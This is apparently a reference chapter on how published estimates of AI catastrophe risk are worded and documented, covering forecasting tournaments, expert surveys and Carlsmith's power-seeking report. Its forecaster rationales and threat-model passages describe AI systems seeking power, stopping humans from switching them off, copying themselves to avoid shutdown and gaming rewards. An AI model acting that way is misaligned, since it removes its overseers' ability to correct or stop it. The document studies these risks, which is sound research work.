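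In a randomised test in June 2021, 1,284 people predicted ten quantities for the end of that month, such as temperatures, oil prices and COVID-19 cases. One group could win money for accuracy, another for coming close to a panel of superforecasters (reciprocal scoring), and a third only by lottery. The median errors were −0.53 for the accuracy group, −0.52 for the reciprocal scoring group and −0.34 for the lottery group, on a scale where lower is better. On a second measure, which used the forecasters' full ranges, reciprocal scoring did slightly worse than rewards for accuracy (−0.51 against −0.61) but still better than the lottery.

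The test shows that reciprocal scoring can motivate people to do their research when the answer will be known in less than a month. AI extinction is a harder case, because the argument about Anna, Bob and Charlie depends on careful people expecting to reach the same answer. Experts and superforecasters had months to work on the question, and their estimates still differed by a factor of eight.

Participants who were best at predicting others' forecasts also gave lower risks. Among the top fifth of scorers in each group, the median estimate of the risk of human extinction from AI by 2100 was 0.088% for superforecasters and 0.24% for experts, although only five experts were in that top fifth. If skill at predicting other people's views carries over to predicting events, these lower figures deserve more weight. But Hadshar notes that superforecasters outscored experts only because they were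 better at predicting other superforecasters. Superforecasters are a small community and often discuss forecasts with each other, so their scores may partly reflect how well they know each other's views.

### From the arguments to the numbers

Hadshar's summary quotes the team rationales at length and gives the team's number beside each quotation. The most common argument against extinction was that killing everyone would be difficult in practice. Team 339 wrote that tracking down enough people would be "incredibly resource intensive", and Team 344 pointed out that about two million people live in the Sahara and perhaps ten thousand in tribes without outside contact. Other teams described how AI could cause extinction. Team 341 argued that an AI trying to maximise its reward would have a reason to stop humans from switching it off. Team 338 imagined an AI that removes oxygen from the air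 to keep metal from corroding, and kills people as a side effect.

These passages describe what the forecasters considered, but not how much weight they gave each argument. Two forecasters could therefore agree with the same rationale and still give very different estimates. Suppose both accept a 2% chance of an AI catastrophe and agree that killing everyone would be extremely difficult. If one thinks a fifth of catastrophes would end in extinction and the other thinks one in a thousand would, their estimates of extinction risk are 0.4% and 0.002%.

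The published median for extinction by 2100, divided by the median for catastrophe, is about 18% (0.38/2.13) for superforecasters and 25% (3/12) for experts. This suggests that the groups disagreed much more about whether AI would cause a catastrophe than about whether a catastrophe would kill almost everyone. This is only a rough guide, since a ratio of two medians need not match what any one forecaster believes.

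A question about disease shows what a better record looks like. Teams had to estimate the chance that a natural pathogen would kill more than 1% of humanity within five years. Most started from history and put the rate of such epidemics at about 0.3–0.35% a year. Over the 78 years to 2100 this gives

1 − 0.997<sup>78</sup> ≈ 21%, and 1 − 0.9965<sup>78</sup> ≈ 24%

which agrees with the 20–24% that several teams reported. A critic can dispute which epidemics belong in the count and recalculate the result. But the teams then listed reasons to depart from this figure, such as vaccines on one side and faster travel on the other, and Williams reports that they often didn't weigh these against each other. The final medians were below the historical rate, and the record doesn't explain why they were lower by that particular amount. The AI teams lacked even the historical starting point.

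Conditional forecasts can partly fill this gap. In a survey after the tournament, 78 superforecasters estimated the risk of extinction by 2100 on the assumption that artificial general intelligence (AGI), defined as cheap AI that can fully replace human labour, arrives by 2070. Their median was 1%. Without that assumption, the same people's median for extinction from AI was 0.225%. Someone who gave both answers could assign AGI by 2070 a probability of at most 22.5%, because 22.5% × 1% accounts for all of the 0.225%. A reader who considers AGI by 2070 80% likely, but otherwise trusts the superforecasters, would therefore put the risk at 0.8% or more. Without the conditional forecast, this reader would have no way to adjust the 0.225%.

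Publishing rationales also exposes mistakes in how people use them. Team 343 suggested that an AI might make the planet too cold for humans to live on, because computers run better in the cold. The original rationale listed this among the arguments for a *lower* risk. Hadshar noticed the error and moved the argument, but anyone who had only counted the arguments on each side would have got the wrong totals.

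### Few minds changed

According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, few participants changed their minds, even among the most active, although the tournament offered money for persuading others.

Some of the reasons may be mundane. Participants who commented on the announcement recalled that colleagues' notes often seemed hastily written, and that feedback could take more than a week, by which time they had forgotten their own reasoning. One had spent about 90 minutes on a single forecast about pandemics. Another doubted that comment threads suited such complicated subjects and would have preferred calls. A rationale that takes an hour to write may also take considerable effort to read, so readers may skip it.

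Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, offer a less flattering explanation for why participants' views did not move closer together. Four months of discussion should bring people who weigh evidence impartially closer to agreement. The lack of movement is easier to explain if participants looked for evidence that confirmed their views, and did so more freely when their forecasts would not soon be tested. In support, the paper reports that the people most worried about AI made extreme forecasts about the distant future but not about the next few years, and that they overestimated how worried others were about the long term.

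This pattern fits the explanation but doesn't prove it, because someone who believes AI will become dangerous only once it far surpasses humans would also give ordinary short-term forecasts and extreme long-term ones.

### Two groups who understood each other

The institute then tested whether more contact would help by running an *adversarial collaboration*, a project in which opponents work together to find out why they disagree. In April and May 2023 it brought together 11 people who were sceptical about AI risk, nine of them superforecasters, and 11 experts who were concerned about it. For eight weeks they read background material, wrote to each other and talked on video calls. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

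| Median answer | Sceptics | Concerned |
|---|---|---|
| Existential catastrophe from AI by 2100, at the start | 0.10% | 25% |
| The same, at the end | 0.12% | 20% |
| AI better than humans in over 95% of economically relevant domains by 2100 | 90% | 88% |
| Severe harm from AI within 1,000 years | 30% | 40% |
| When AI will replace humans as the main force shaping the future | 2450 | 2045 |

The organisers chose people who disagreed strongly and found the concerned group through the project's funder and the effective altruism movement, so the 25% figure does not measure expert opinion in general.

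The Forecasting Research Institute reports that each group could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding was not the main reason they disagreed. The groups also did not expect events in the next few years to settle the disagreement. They searched for *cruxes*, questions that would be answered by 2030 and whose answers would change their estimates the most. One of the best was whether independent testers would find that an AI can copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. On average, the groups expected the answer to one of the top cruxes to narrow the gap of 22.7 percentage points between their estimates by only about 1.2 points.

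The sceptics gave such a finding only about a 1% chance, but said it would raise their estimate of the risk from 0.1% to 1%. For these numbers to be consistent, the absence of such a finding should lower their estimate only to about 0.09%, since 0.01 × 1% + 0.99 × 0.09% ≈ 0.1%. Few published estimates of AI risk state their grounds for revision this precisely.

Much of the disagreement was about timing. Both groups expected very capable AI this century, and their estimates of severe harm over the next thousand years were only ten percentage points apart. Those estimates are not directly comparable with the forecasts for 2100, because they also covered outcomes other than extinction, such as a large fall in population or well-being. A reader who knew only the 0.1% and 25% figures might conclude that the sceptics thought AI was safe, but many of them considered their own figures worryingly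 high.

The groups also started from different historical comparisons. The sceptics reasoned that the world usually changes slowly, while the concerned group noted that more intelligent species, such as humans, have often wiped out less intelligent ones when they arrived. Neither group derived a percentage from these comparisons in its written record. But the comparisons explain more of the gap between their estimates than any list of arguments about nanobots or bioweapons, and outsiders can debate which one fits AI better.

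### The forecasts that have come due

By 2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports that superforecasters and experts in the relevant field were about equally accurate. Both did far better than members of the public, but individual forecasters did not beat simple rules that predict no change or extend the current trend. The median of everyone's forecasts was considerably more accurate than individual forecasts.

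Both groups underestimated AI progress. Superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance, and experts 8.6%, that an AI system would reach gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025, and one did so that month. Across this result and three AI benchmarks, superforecasters gave an average probability of 9.7% to the outcomes that occurred, and experts gave 24.6%.

The four results about AI progress may be weak evidence for trusting the experts' 3% over the superforecasters' 0.38%, because they are closely related and may amount to a single surprise. The experts also expected faster progress than the superforecasters did on climate technology, and there they were less accurate. Their median forecast for the cost of green hydrogen in 2024 was $3.50 per kilogram and the superforecasters' was $4.50, but the actual cost was $7.50. Perhaps the experts expected more from new technology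 in general and happened to be right about AI. Across all participants, the institute found almost no correlation between accuracy on these questions and beliefs about long-term risk.

The written reasons let readers test individual arguments against later evidence. In 2022 some teams argued that AI experts had a record of excessive optimism, or that current methods would soon reach their limits. The benchmark results count against both arguments, but they don't test whether an AI could find and kill people in every village in the Sahara. A forecaster whose 0.1% rested mainly on slow progress should now raise it, while one who relied on the difficulty of killing everyone has less reason to. Readers can't distinguish these two forecasters using the published medians, but they could have done so with individual rationales that gave a weight to each argument.

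### A share of votes reported as a probability

In June 2025 the institute began the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which surveys more than 300 experts, 60 superforecasters and 1,400 members of the public, with monthly waves planned until 2028. For the panel's first report, which covers three waves of questions, the institute analysed 1.7 million words of rationales to find out where panelists disagreed and why they were uncertain.

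The first report's best-documented error was in how it described a question, not in those rationales. The institute had described three scenarios for AI in 2030 (slow, moderate and rapid progress) and announced that the average expert saw a 23% chance of the rapid one. In November 2025 a reader looked up the question and found that it asked what percentage of the panel would, at the end of 2030, choose each scenario as the best match for what had happened, rather than how probable each scenario was.

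A forecast of the share of a panel that will call AI progress "rapid" could give either the most likely share or the average of the possible shares. Suppose a panelist is sure that progress will be either unmistakably rapid, with a 51% chance, or negligible. Nearly everyone on the panel will choose "rapid" in the first case, and nearly no one will in the second. The panelist could answer close to 100%, the most likely share, or 51%, the average. Another panelist may be certain that progress will be hard to classify and that 51% of the panel will call it rapid. A reader who sees only "51%" cannot tell which panelist wrote it.

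One of the report's authors at first defended the wording by citing earlier work on predicting other people's judgments, including reciprocal scoring. But participants in the tournament predicted other people's probabilities, so their answers were at least estimates of a probability, whereas answers to the panel's question were estimates of a vote.

By early December the institute had revised the report, which now states that the average expert expects 23% of panelists to say the world most closely resembles the rapid scenario. The number stayed the same, but with the new wording readers can no longer compare it directly with someone else's probability of rapid progress.

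The wording of a question can also change the answers. In a survey of the public that accompanied the 2022 tournament, the median estimate of human extinction by 2100 was 5% when people answered in percentages. When they answered in the form "1 in X" and saw examples such as the chance of being struck by lightning, the median was 1 in 15 million, or 750,000 times lower. An employee of the institute, commenting in a personal capacity, expected a smaller effect on experts and superforecasters, who are more used to the subject or to probabilities. Even a far smaller effect could matter, because the two groups' medians for AI extinction differ by only a factor of eight. A record of an AI catastrophe estimate should therefore include the exact question, the form of the answer and any examples the forecaster saw.

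## Published AI catastrophe figures and the records behind them

People publish AI catastrophe estimates in lectures, interviews, books and surveys, and the records behind them differ widely. Six examples cover most of the range:

- Paul Christiano, who helped invent the training of AI on human feedback and recently joined OpenAI's board, opened a lecture series in Toronto in November 2026 by warning of "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next 3 years", as Wells reported in *Driverless* (2026).
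- Elon Musk has put P(doom) at around 20%, one of several figures that Scribner lists by name.
- The philosopher Toby Ord gave AI a one-in-ten chance of causing an existential catastrophe in the book *The Precipice* (2020).
- AI researchers gave a median of 5% in a survey by the research group AI Impacts, which Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) describe in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*.
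- AI models gave 10% when *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) put the same question to 241 of them.
- The 21.5% chance of catastrophe from dangerous AI capabilities, mentioned earlier, comes from a Delphi study. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed 272 experts in three rounds and showed them one another's anonymous reasons in between.

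The table compares what accompanies each figure with the eight fields of a full record. A dash means the figure came with nothing for that field, though the author may have written more elsewhere.

| Field | Christiano | Musk | Ord | AI researchers | AI models | Delphi experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Event and threshold | AI systems are in charge and people cannot stop them | – | Humanity loses its long-term potential | Extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment | Same as for the researchers | More than 1 million deaths, $100 billion in losses, or comparable harm |
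| Period | Three years | – | 100 years | None | None | Five years, to September 2030 |
| Conditions | – | – | Allows for efforts to prevent it | – | – | Nobody adds new AI safeguards |
| Evidence | Recent AI results in mathematics, among others | – | Several pages on AI, with references | – | A brief explanation from each model | Optional written reasons |
| Weighing | – | – | In general terms | – | – | – |
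| Derivation | – | – | Starts from a roughly even chance that AI outperforms humans this century | Median of 1,321 answers | Average of five runs for each model | Mean of the experts' answers |
| Author and date | Named, November 2026 | Named, no date | Named, 2020 | A group, October 2023 | Models from 33 developers, 2026 | A group, September–November 2025 |
| Grounds for revision | – | – | – | – | – | – |

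The Delphi study has the fullest record. Its experts divided 100 percentage points among five levels of severity, from negligible to catastrophic, and Saeri and colleagues published the data. An outsider can recalculate the 21.5% and read the experts' reasons, but cannot retrace how an expert chose 20 points instead of 5.

The AI models' estimates are more fully documented than the human researchers'. Each comes with a 90% interval, an explanation, and the model's choice of the most likely cause from four options. These estimates are weak evidence about the risk itself, since the models were trained on text that includes people's published estimates and may partly be repeating them.

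Lists of P(doom) figures are the hardest to use. Scribner gives the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy's estimate as 99.99%, while Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, gives it as 99% and cites a post from 2024. The chance of avoiding catastrophe is a hundred times higher under Field's figure than under Scribner's, and readers cannot tell whether Yampolskiy's view changed or somebody rounded. The table omits Field's own survey because, despite the paper's title, the questions it describes ask experts how much they agree with statements rather than what probability they assign.

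### One warning in several wordings

Christiano described the danger in several ways within ten weeks. In September 2026, *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) quoted Christiano as seeing a "meaningful risk" of irreversible loss of control "in the very near term". In the Toronto lecture, Christiano called this a "high risk" within three years, and "something like a coin flip" if AI development continues as fast as possible. A week later, in the interview *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026), Christiano said the risk over the next year was "more like a 10% risk than a 1% risk", and significantly more than 10% if developers take no precautions that would slow them down.

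The numbers are consistent. If the yearly risk is constant, a 50% risk over three years is about 21% a year (1 − 0.5<sup>1/3</sup> ≈ 0.21). Christiano thinks much of the risk comes later, so the first year's risk should be below 21%, but it could still be "significantly more" than 10%.

In the interview, Christiano also gave part of the missing derivation. He saw about a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year if the industry doesn't slow down. If only a superintelligent AI could take over that soon, a takeover risk above 10% implies that such an AI, once built, would have a more than 30% chance of taking over (10/33). A reader who accepts the 30% but sees only a 5% chance of superintelligence within a year would put the risk at 1.5%.

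Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*, reports the evidence that changed Christiano's view. It included a finding by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and hundreds of mathematical results that AI systems produced in about a month. US intelligence analysts have to give similar explanations when their views change. But in the reported explanation, Christiano doesn't say how far each piece of evidence moved the estimate.

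Christiano called the risk more like 10% than 1%, which someone who thinks it is 6% could also say, so Constantin's headline makes the number firmer than he did. The headline also identifies Christiano as an OpenAI board member, although he was speaking as a private citizen. Wells's subtitle changes the claim to "AI will probably kill most of us". Christiano had said that an AI accident was the most likely cause of death for most people in the room. If AI had a 30% chance of killing someone and no other cause had more than 20%, AI would be the most likely cause, but the person would probably die of something else.

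Official assessments can avoid forecasting by describing the present. According to Scribner, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* said that today's systems cannot cause humanity to lose control. Researchers can test a claim like this on existing models, but they can't test a probability for 2029 that way. The claim holds only until developers release something more capable. Christiano was talking about systems that might exist a year later, so his statement and the report's could both be true.

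### What 10% can mean

Several of these estimates are close to 10%, but they describe very different risks. Christiano's estimate covers one year, Hubinger's ten and Ord's a hundred, while the AI models' estimate has no end date. If the yearly risk were constant, Ord's 10% would be about 0.1% a year. Christiano's, taken as exactly 10%, is nearly a hundred times higher and would compound to 65% over Hubinger's ten years.

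The estimates also cover different events. Hubinger's covers only outcomes in which everyone dies. Christiano's includes a takeover that everyone survives, though he considers it reasonably likely that many people would die in one. Ord's definition also covers outcomes in which the survivors can never rebuild civilisation or escape a permanent tyranny. The 2022 forecasting tournament defined "extinction" as a population below 5,000, so a catastrophe that left a few thousand survivors would count there but not in Hubinger's estimate.

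Two estimates can change order once their conditions are taken into account. In a note to *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?*, Klainerman (2026) mentions one researcher's estimate of roughly 50%, with no time horizon, and another's reported 70% within three years if there is no regulation or slowdown. If the second researcher also saw a 60% chance of a slowdown that would cut the risk to 10%, their overall estimate would be 0.4 × 70% + 0.6 × 10% = 34%, which is lower than the first researcher's.

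### Two figures sixty times apart

The Delphi experts gave a 21.5% chance of catastrophe by 2030, about 60 times the 0.35% that domain experts gave for the same year in the tournament. Their estimate looks irreconcilable with the tournament's results, which also include a superforecaster estimate of 0.01%.

Different thresholds for what counts as a catastrophe could explain most of this gap. In the tournament, a catastrophe had to kill more than a tenth of humanity, or about 800 million people. In the Delphi study, either a million deaths or a financial loss of more than $100 billion was enough. Saeri and colleagues first set the financial threshold at $10 billion, but raised it because some AI risks already cause more damage than that each year. Scribner's article reprints the 21.5% under the headline *Here's how AI could kill us all*, where a reader could easily mistake it for the chance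 of extinction.

The conditions explain a smaller part of the gap. The Delphi experts assumed business as usual when they gave the 21.5% estimate, while tournament participants had to allow for whatever governments might do. With "pragmatic" safeguards, the Delphi experts' estimate fell to 12%. If that scenario is closer to what the tournament's experts had in mind, the remaining gap is a factor of 34 (12/0.35). The Delphi estimate would then match that of the tournament's experts if about one in 34 of the Delphi study's catastrophes went on to kill a tenth of humanity, and that of the superforecasters if one in 1,200 did.

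Neither fraction is absurd, so the figures may reflect little or no disagreement. There may still be some, since the tournament took place three years earlier, before ChatGPT, and Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that people who volunteer for a survey on AI risk may be more worried than other experts. Asking the same forecasters about several thresholds, as AIRO does, would be one way to find out. Harford reports that AIRO's AI forecasters put the chance of AI killing about a billion people by 2030 at less than 0.5%, which is compatible with both tournament figures.

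The comparison is also rough because the 21.5% covers only one of 24 overlapping risks. The experts gave 18 of them at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe. If those 18 were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be at least 85% (1 − 0.9<sup>18</sup>). But Saeri and colleagues did not ask the experts for this combined probability, and they warn that the risks are probably correlated. If the same few disasters accounted for most of the estimates, the combined figure could be little more than 21.5%.

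Even within the study, experts may have estimated different things. One may have pictured a cyberattack on banks and another the collapse of democracy, since both could count as catastrophic. Saeri and colleagues concede that "authoritarian lock-in" might be closer in severity to 100 million deaths than to one million. They also kept the description of pragmatic safeguards short to avoid steering the answers, so each expert had to imagine a policy.

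### How the question changes the answer

Grace and colleagues tested the effect of wording by randomly giving each researcher one of three questions about human extinction "or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment".

| Cause and period in the question | Answers | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances, no time limit | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% |
| Human inability to control future advanced AI, no time limit | 661 | 10% | 19.4% |
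| Future AI advances, within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% |

Losing control of AI is only one of the ways in which AI advances could cause extinction, so it cannot be more probable than all of them together. Yet the researchers asked about loss of control gave a median probability twice as high as those asked about AI advances in general. Each researcher saw only one version of the question, so no individual contradicted themselves. The means differ by 3.2 percentage points, which chance would not easily produce in groups this large, and the medians differed in the same way in 2022. Perhaps naming a cause makes the outcome easier to imagine.

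Adding a time limit had less effect than one might expect. Either the researchers thought nearly all the risk fell within the next century, or they paid little attention to the limit.

For a fourth question, researchers assumed that AI will one day do every task better and more cheaply than people, and divided 100% among possible outcomes for humanity, from extremely good to extremely bad. Their mean for "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)" was 9%. This is lower than 16.2%, although one would expect it to be higher, because the category is broader than extinction and disempowerment and the researchers were assuming very capable AI. Having to divide the 100% between good and bad outcomes may have lowered the figure.

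The choice of average matters even more because, as in the earthquake studies, a minority of very high answers pulled the mean (16.2%) far above the median (5%). A news story could correctly report either figure as the view of AI researchers.

Grace and colleagues found a much larger effect on forecasts of timing. Researchers expected an even chance that machines could do every task better and more cheaply than humans by 2047, but did not expect the same chance for every occupation until 2116, although an occupation is arguably just a set of tasks. Grace and colleagues see such effects as evidence that even the combined answers are not an accurate guide.

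*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) adapted the AI Impacts question for an audience at Harvard, whose median answer before the event was in the 40–60% band. The audience had chosen to attend an event about AI risk, answered more than two years after the original survey, picked from ranges instead of typing a number, and read a version with an added remark about "unimpeded" development. Any of these differences could have raised the figure, and because they occurred together, nobody can separate their effects.

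The AI Impacts answers are also three years old and come from the 15% of invited researchers who responded. Grace and colleagues looked for signs that non-response had distorted the results and found no large effect. Sandle's *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (2026) reports a newer survey in which more than half of the AI researchers questioned favoured slowing or stopping frontier AI development.

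### Why experts differ

Field surveyed 111 people, mostly academic AI researchers, to find out why they disagreed about AI risk. Their beliefs fell into two clusters. One group saw AI as a tool that people can control, and tended to think catastrophic risks were overstated. The other expected advanced AI to develop drives of its own, such as self-preservation.

Field also asked how well respondents knew ideas from AI safety research, such as *instrumental convergence*, the argument that AI systems with very different goals would all have reason to preserve themselves. Respondents who knew this idea better were less likely to call catastrophic risks overstated. Field suggests that some scepticism may come from unfamiliarity with the research more than from disagreement with it.

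The evidence for this is weak. The correlation is −0.23, so familiarity accounts for only about 5% of the variation in answers. The direction of causation is also unclear, because people who already worry about AI are more likely to read about AI safety or work in it. Grace and colleagues similarly found that researchers who had thought more about AI risk gave higher estimates, but the direction of causation is unclear there too.

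Field's own experiment is evidence against the explanation. Respondents read a short passage, which for most was a warning about advanced technology, and their opinions hardly changed. A few minutes of reading is a weak test, but the sceptics in the 2023 adversarial collaboration also hardly changed their estimates after eight weeks.

Field's paper also contains an error that readers can find by comparing its abstract with its results. The abstract says that only 21% of the experts had heard of instrumental convergence. According to the results, 21% knew it well or fairly well, while 63% had either never heard of it or had only heard of it. The other 37% knew at least a little about it, so more than 21% must have heard of it.

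Saeri and colleagues found that experts disagreed most about the probability of the worst outcomes, especially for risks with no historical record, such as misaligned AI. Experts can start from a record when they estimate cybercrime risk, but an estimate for a risk without one depends more on general assumptions about AI, which authors could write down. For example, 35% of Field's respondents agreed that people can always turn off an AI that behaves badly. If an author listed this assumption beside a 1% estimate, readers who reject it would know which part of the estimate to change.

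## Carlsmith's estimate put through the documentation standards

*Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021) estimates the chance that AI systems will permanently take control away from humanity by 2070. It lists the assumptions behind the estimate and gives each a probability. Joseph Carlsmith wrote the report as part of his job as an analyst at Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation that funds work on AI risk.

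Carlsmith's argument is about what he calls APS systems. These have *advanced* capabilities, meaning they outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring power, such as scientific research or persuasion. They also make and carry out *plans*, and have enough *strategic* awareness to understand what they could gain from power over people.

Carlsmith splits the argument into six premises. Each probability assumes that the earlier premises are true.

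| Premise, by 2070 | Probability | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Developers can build APS systems at an affordable cost | 65% | 65% |
| 2. They have strong incentives to do so | 80% | 52% |
| 3. Systems that avoid unintended power-seeking are much harder to build than systems that don't but still look attractive to use | 40% | 20.8% |
| 4. Some systems in use seek power and cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 13.5% |
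| 5. The power-seeking grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| 6. This loss of power is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith rounds the result to 5% and would add a percentage point or two for disasters that don't fit all six premises, such as one caused by a system that doesn't meet the APS definition.

Readers who disagree with the probability of one premise can replace it and recalculate. Carlsmith encourages them to do this with the first premise, because the report doesn't discuss the forecast of AI progress behind the 65%. Changing the 65% to 95% raises the product of the first four premises from 13.5% to 19.8%, and the final figure from 5.1% to 7.5%.

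In May 2022 Carlsmith added a note that the overall estimate had risen above 10%, but gave no new figures for the premises and no reason for the change. The US consistency standard would have required an explanation. Even certainty about the first premise would raise the product only to 7.9%. If only one premise changed, it must have been the third or the fifth, rising from 40% to at least 78%. But Carlsmith may have raised several at once.

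### Reasoning transparency

Open Philanthropy encourages its researchers to practise *reasoning transparency*. In a 2017 guide, Luke Muehlhauser recommends that writers open with a summary linked to the details, identify the most important considerations, and say how confident they are in each major claim and what support they have for it.

The guide's list of kinds of support covers how closely the author examined a source, a detail the IPCC and US intelligence rules mostly leave out. It distinguishes studies the author examined carefully from ones they only skimmed, and studies they feel qualified to assess from ones they don't. Muehlhauser's own reports contain phrases such as "Supposedly (I haven't checked)".

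Authors can also say when they settled on a number before identifying their reasons for it. Muehlhauser did this for his estimates of the probability that various animals are conscious. He explained that he started with intuitive probabilities, asked himself which factors seemed to have influenced them, and then filled in a table of those factors. Without this explanation, readers might think he had calculated the probabilities from the table.

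Carlsmith similarly admits in a footnote that he knows one experiment only from a book's description. He also warns that most people he discusses AI risk with are worried about it, which probably affects his judgment. His central estimate varies between about 1% and 10% depending on his mood and what he has been thinking about. Setting all the premises to low or high values gives a range of about 1% to 40%.

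Open Philanthropy says in *How We're Thinking About Openness and Information Sharing* that it does not aim for near-comprehensive explanation. Carlsmith presents his 5% estimate as a personal view in his forum post *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI*, so readers can't assume that Open Philanthropy based its grants on it.

### Where the reviewers disagreed

Open Philanthropy asked outsiders to review the report and published many of their answers. In its standard form for reviewers, *Alignment report reviewer questions*, it asked for rough probabilities and acknowledged that some claims were imprecise. It also recommended a $231,000 contract with the forecasting company Good Judgment for a review by superforecasters, whose final forecasts date from May 2023.

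The table gives the answers in per cent. It omits two reviewers who merged or skipped premises.

| Reviewer | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leopold Aschenbrenner | 25 | 80 | 40 | 65 | 20 | 50 | 0.5 |
| Ben Garfinkel | 30 | 80 | 15 | 50 | 30 | 75 | 0.4 |
| Daniel Kokotajlo | 77 | 90 | 75 | 90 | 95 | 98 | 65 |
| Ben Levinstein | 75 | 65 | 65 | 80 | 50 | 90 | 12 |
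| Eli Lifland | 65 | 90 | 75 | 90 | 80 | 95 | 30 |
| Neel Nanda | 65 | 50 | 70 | 63 | 64 | 98 | 9 |
| Christian Tarsney | 55 | 80 | 50 | 40 | 50 | 80 | 3.5 |
| David Thorstad | 75 | 20 | 0.1 | 30 | 0.5 | 98 | 0.00002 |
| David Wallace | 10 | 80 | 30 | 95 | 75 | – | 2 |
| Anonymous software engineer | 90 | 50 | 80 | 10 | 90 | 70 | 2 |
| Superforecasters (median) | 80 | 90 | 58 | 25 | 5 | 40 | 1 |
| Carlsmith | 65 | 80 | 40 | 65 | 40 | 95 | 5 |

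Aschenbrenner's overall figure is a tenth of Carlsmith's, but the two agree exactly on premises 2 to 4. Aschenbrenner expects APS systems to take longer, thinks people could more easily correct them, and doubts that a world run by AI would necessarily be bad.

The superforecasters were more pessimistic than Carlsmith about the first three premises and more optimistic about the last three. Part of that gap is about ethics. In *Superforecasting the premises in "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, Carlsmith calls the sixth premise largely an ethical question, and sees this as a further reason not to defer to the superforecasters' 40%. If they had accepted his 95%, the product of their medians would have more than doubled, from about 0.2% to 0.5%.

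### Three records for one premise

The third premise is a good test for the conventions because the final figure depends heavily on it. If the other five premises stay at Carlsmith's values, Garfinkel's 15% for the third gives a final figure of 1.9%, and the software engineer's 80% gives 10.3%.

The three records below are this reference's own illustrations. They use the evidence in Carlsmith's 2021 report and the reviewers' numbers. An IPCC-style traceable account might read:

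> If developers can build APS systems and have strong incentives to do so, preventing unintended power-seeking may be much harder than building systems that seek power but look attractive to use (limited evidence, low agreement). Simple AI systems have learned goals their designers did not intend. One system was rewarded for hitting green blocks along the course of a boat race, and it drove in circles, hitting the same blocks repeatedly. In a simulated game of hide-and-seek, AI players learned to seize blocks and ramps without being directly rewarded for it. Neither experiment involved an APS system, and the designers of the hide-and-seek game were not trying to discourage players from seizing objects. The other evidence consists of conceptual arguments and an analogy with evolution, which selected humans for passing on their genes but produced people who use birth control. But training against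 visible power-seeking may remove most of it, developers can restrict what a system is able to do, and tests may reveal problems before release. Ten reviewers gave this premise probabilities from 0.1% to 80%.

The evidence counts as limited because every experiment used a system far simpler than the ones in question. The arguments also overlap, so they aren't several independent lines of evidence. Agreement counts as low because the reviewers' estimates range from 15% to 80%, even without Thorstad's 0.1%. A real IPCC team would have to consider the whole research community, which a dozen reviewers chosen by one funder don't represent well.

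For the pedigree matrix, the four criteria for emissions data described earlier will do, although nobody designed them for forecasts.

| Criterion | Score (0–4) | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Proxy | 1 | Goals learned by simple game-playing systems are only weakly related to those of APS systems |
| Empirical basis | 1 | The 40% is an educated guess, informed by a few experiments |
| Method | 1 | Nobody knows how reliable personal probabilities are for premises like this one |
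| Validation | 0 | No APS system existed to compare the estimate with |

The strength is 3/16, or about 0.19, below the 0.28 that Dutch experts gave the assumed solvent content of imported paint. A more generous scorer could give the method a 2 because Carlsmith cross-checked the result with a shorter version of the argument. That would raise the strength to 0.25. Either way, the premise is weak and strongly influences the result, a combination that NUSAP's users treat as a warning.

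An intelligence-style judgment, followed by a source summary statement, might read:

> Avoiding unintended power-seeking is unlikely (40%) to prove much harder than building systems that seek power but look attractive to use. We have low confidence in this judgment because nobody has yet built an APS system. Our judgment depends mainly on one report, whose author works for a funder of AI safety research and talks mostly to people who share its concerns. We rely more on the report's conceptual arguments than on its experiments, which support those arguments only for simple systems. We have only a second-hand account of one experiment, in which simulated creatures starved rather than leave their trees. We cannot tell from our sources whether training against visible power-seeking would also remove the hidden kind. We assume that developers will keep selecting systems by their performance without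 fully understanding them. We would lower the 40% if researchers learned to read a system's goals from its internal workings, and raise it if systems that passed their tests went on to seek power in use.

"Unlikely" is the correct US term for 40%, but it could mislead a reader who skips the number. On the IPCC scale, 40% is "about as likely as not". The confidence level is "low" because the main evidence is indirect, though ODNI has no common definition of confidence levels that would rule out "moderate".

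### Whether to publish the 40%

IPCC authors would probably not publish the 40%. With limited evidence and low agreement, they could report only those two ratings, and Mastrandrea and colleagues would have them explain the governing factors and key indicators instead of giving a number. A team that rated the agreement as medium would still struggle to claim the high confidence normally required to give a likelihood.

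Analysts following ODNI's directive would make the opposite decision and publish a likelihood, explaining how weak its basis is. ODNI tells them to provide every judgment that would be useful to their readers, and not to "avoid difficult judgments in order to minimize the risk of being wrong".

One argument for withholding the number and reporting only a rating such as "limited evidence, low agreement" is that nobody could then compare it with forecasts of different events. Hadshar lists Carlsmith's 13.5% product, rounded to 14%, beside the 2022 tournament's forecasts that AI will kill more than 10% of humanity. But Carlsmith's fourth premise requires a trillion dollars of damage and doesn't require any deaths. By an estimate he cites, COVID-19 cost the United States alone 16 times as much. Hadshar gives the wording of the premises in a footnote and warns that definitions may differ, but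 anyone who copies only the table will compare two very different events.

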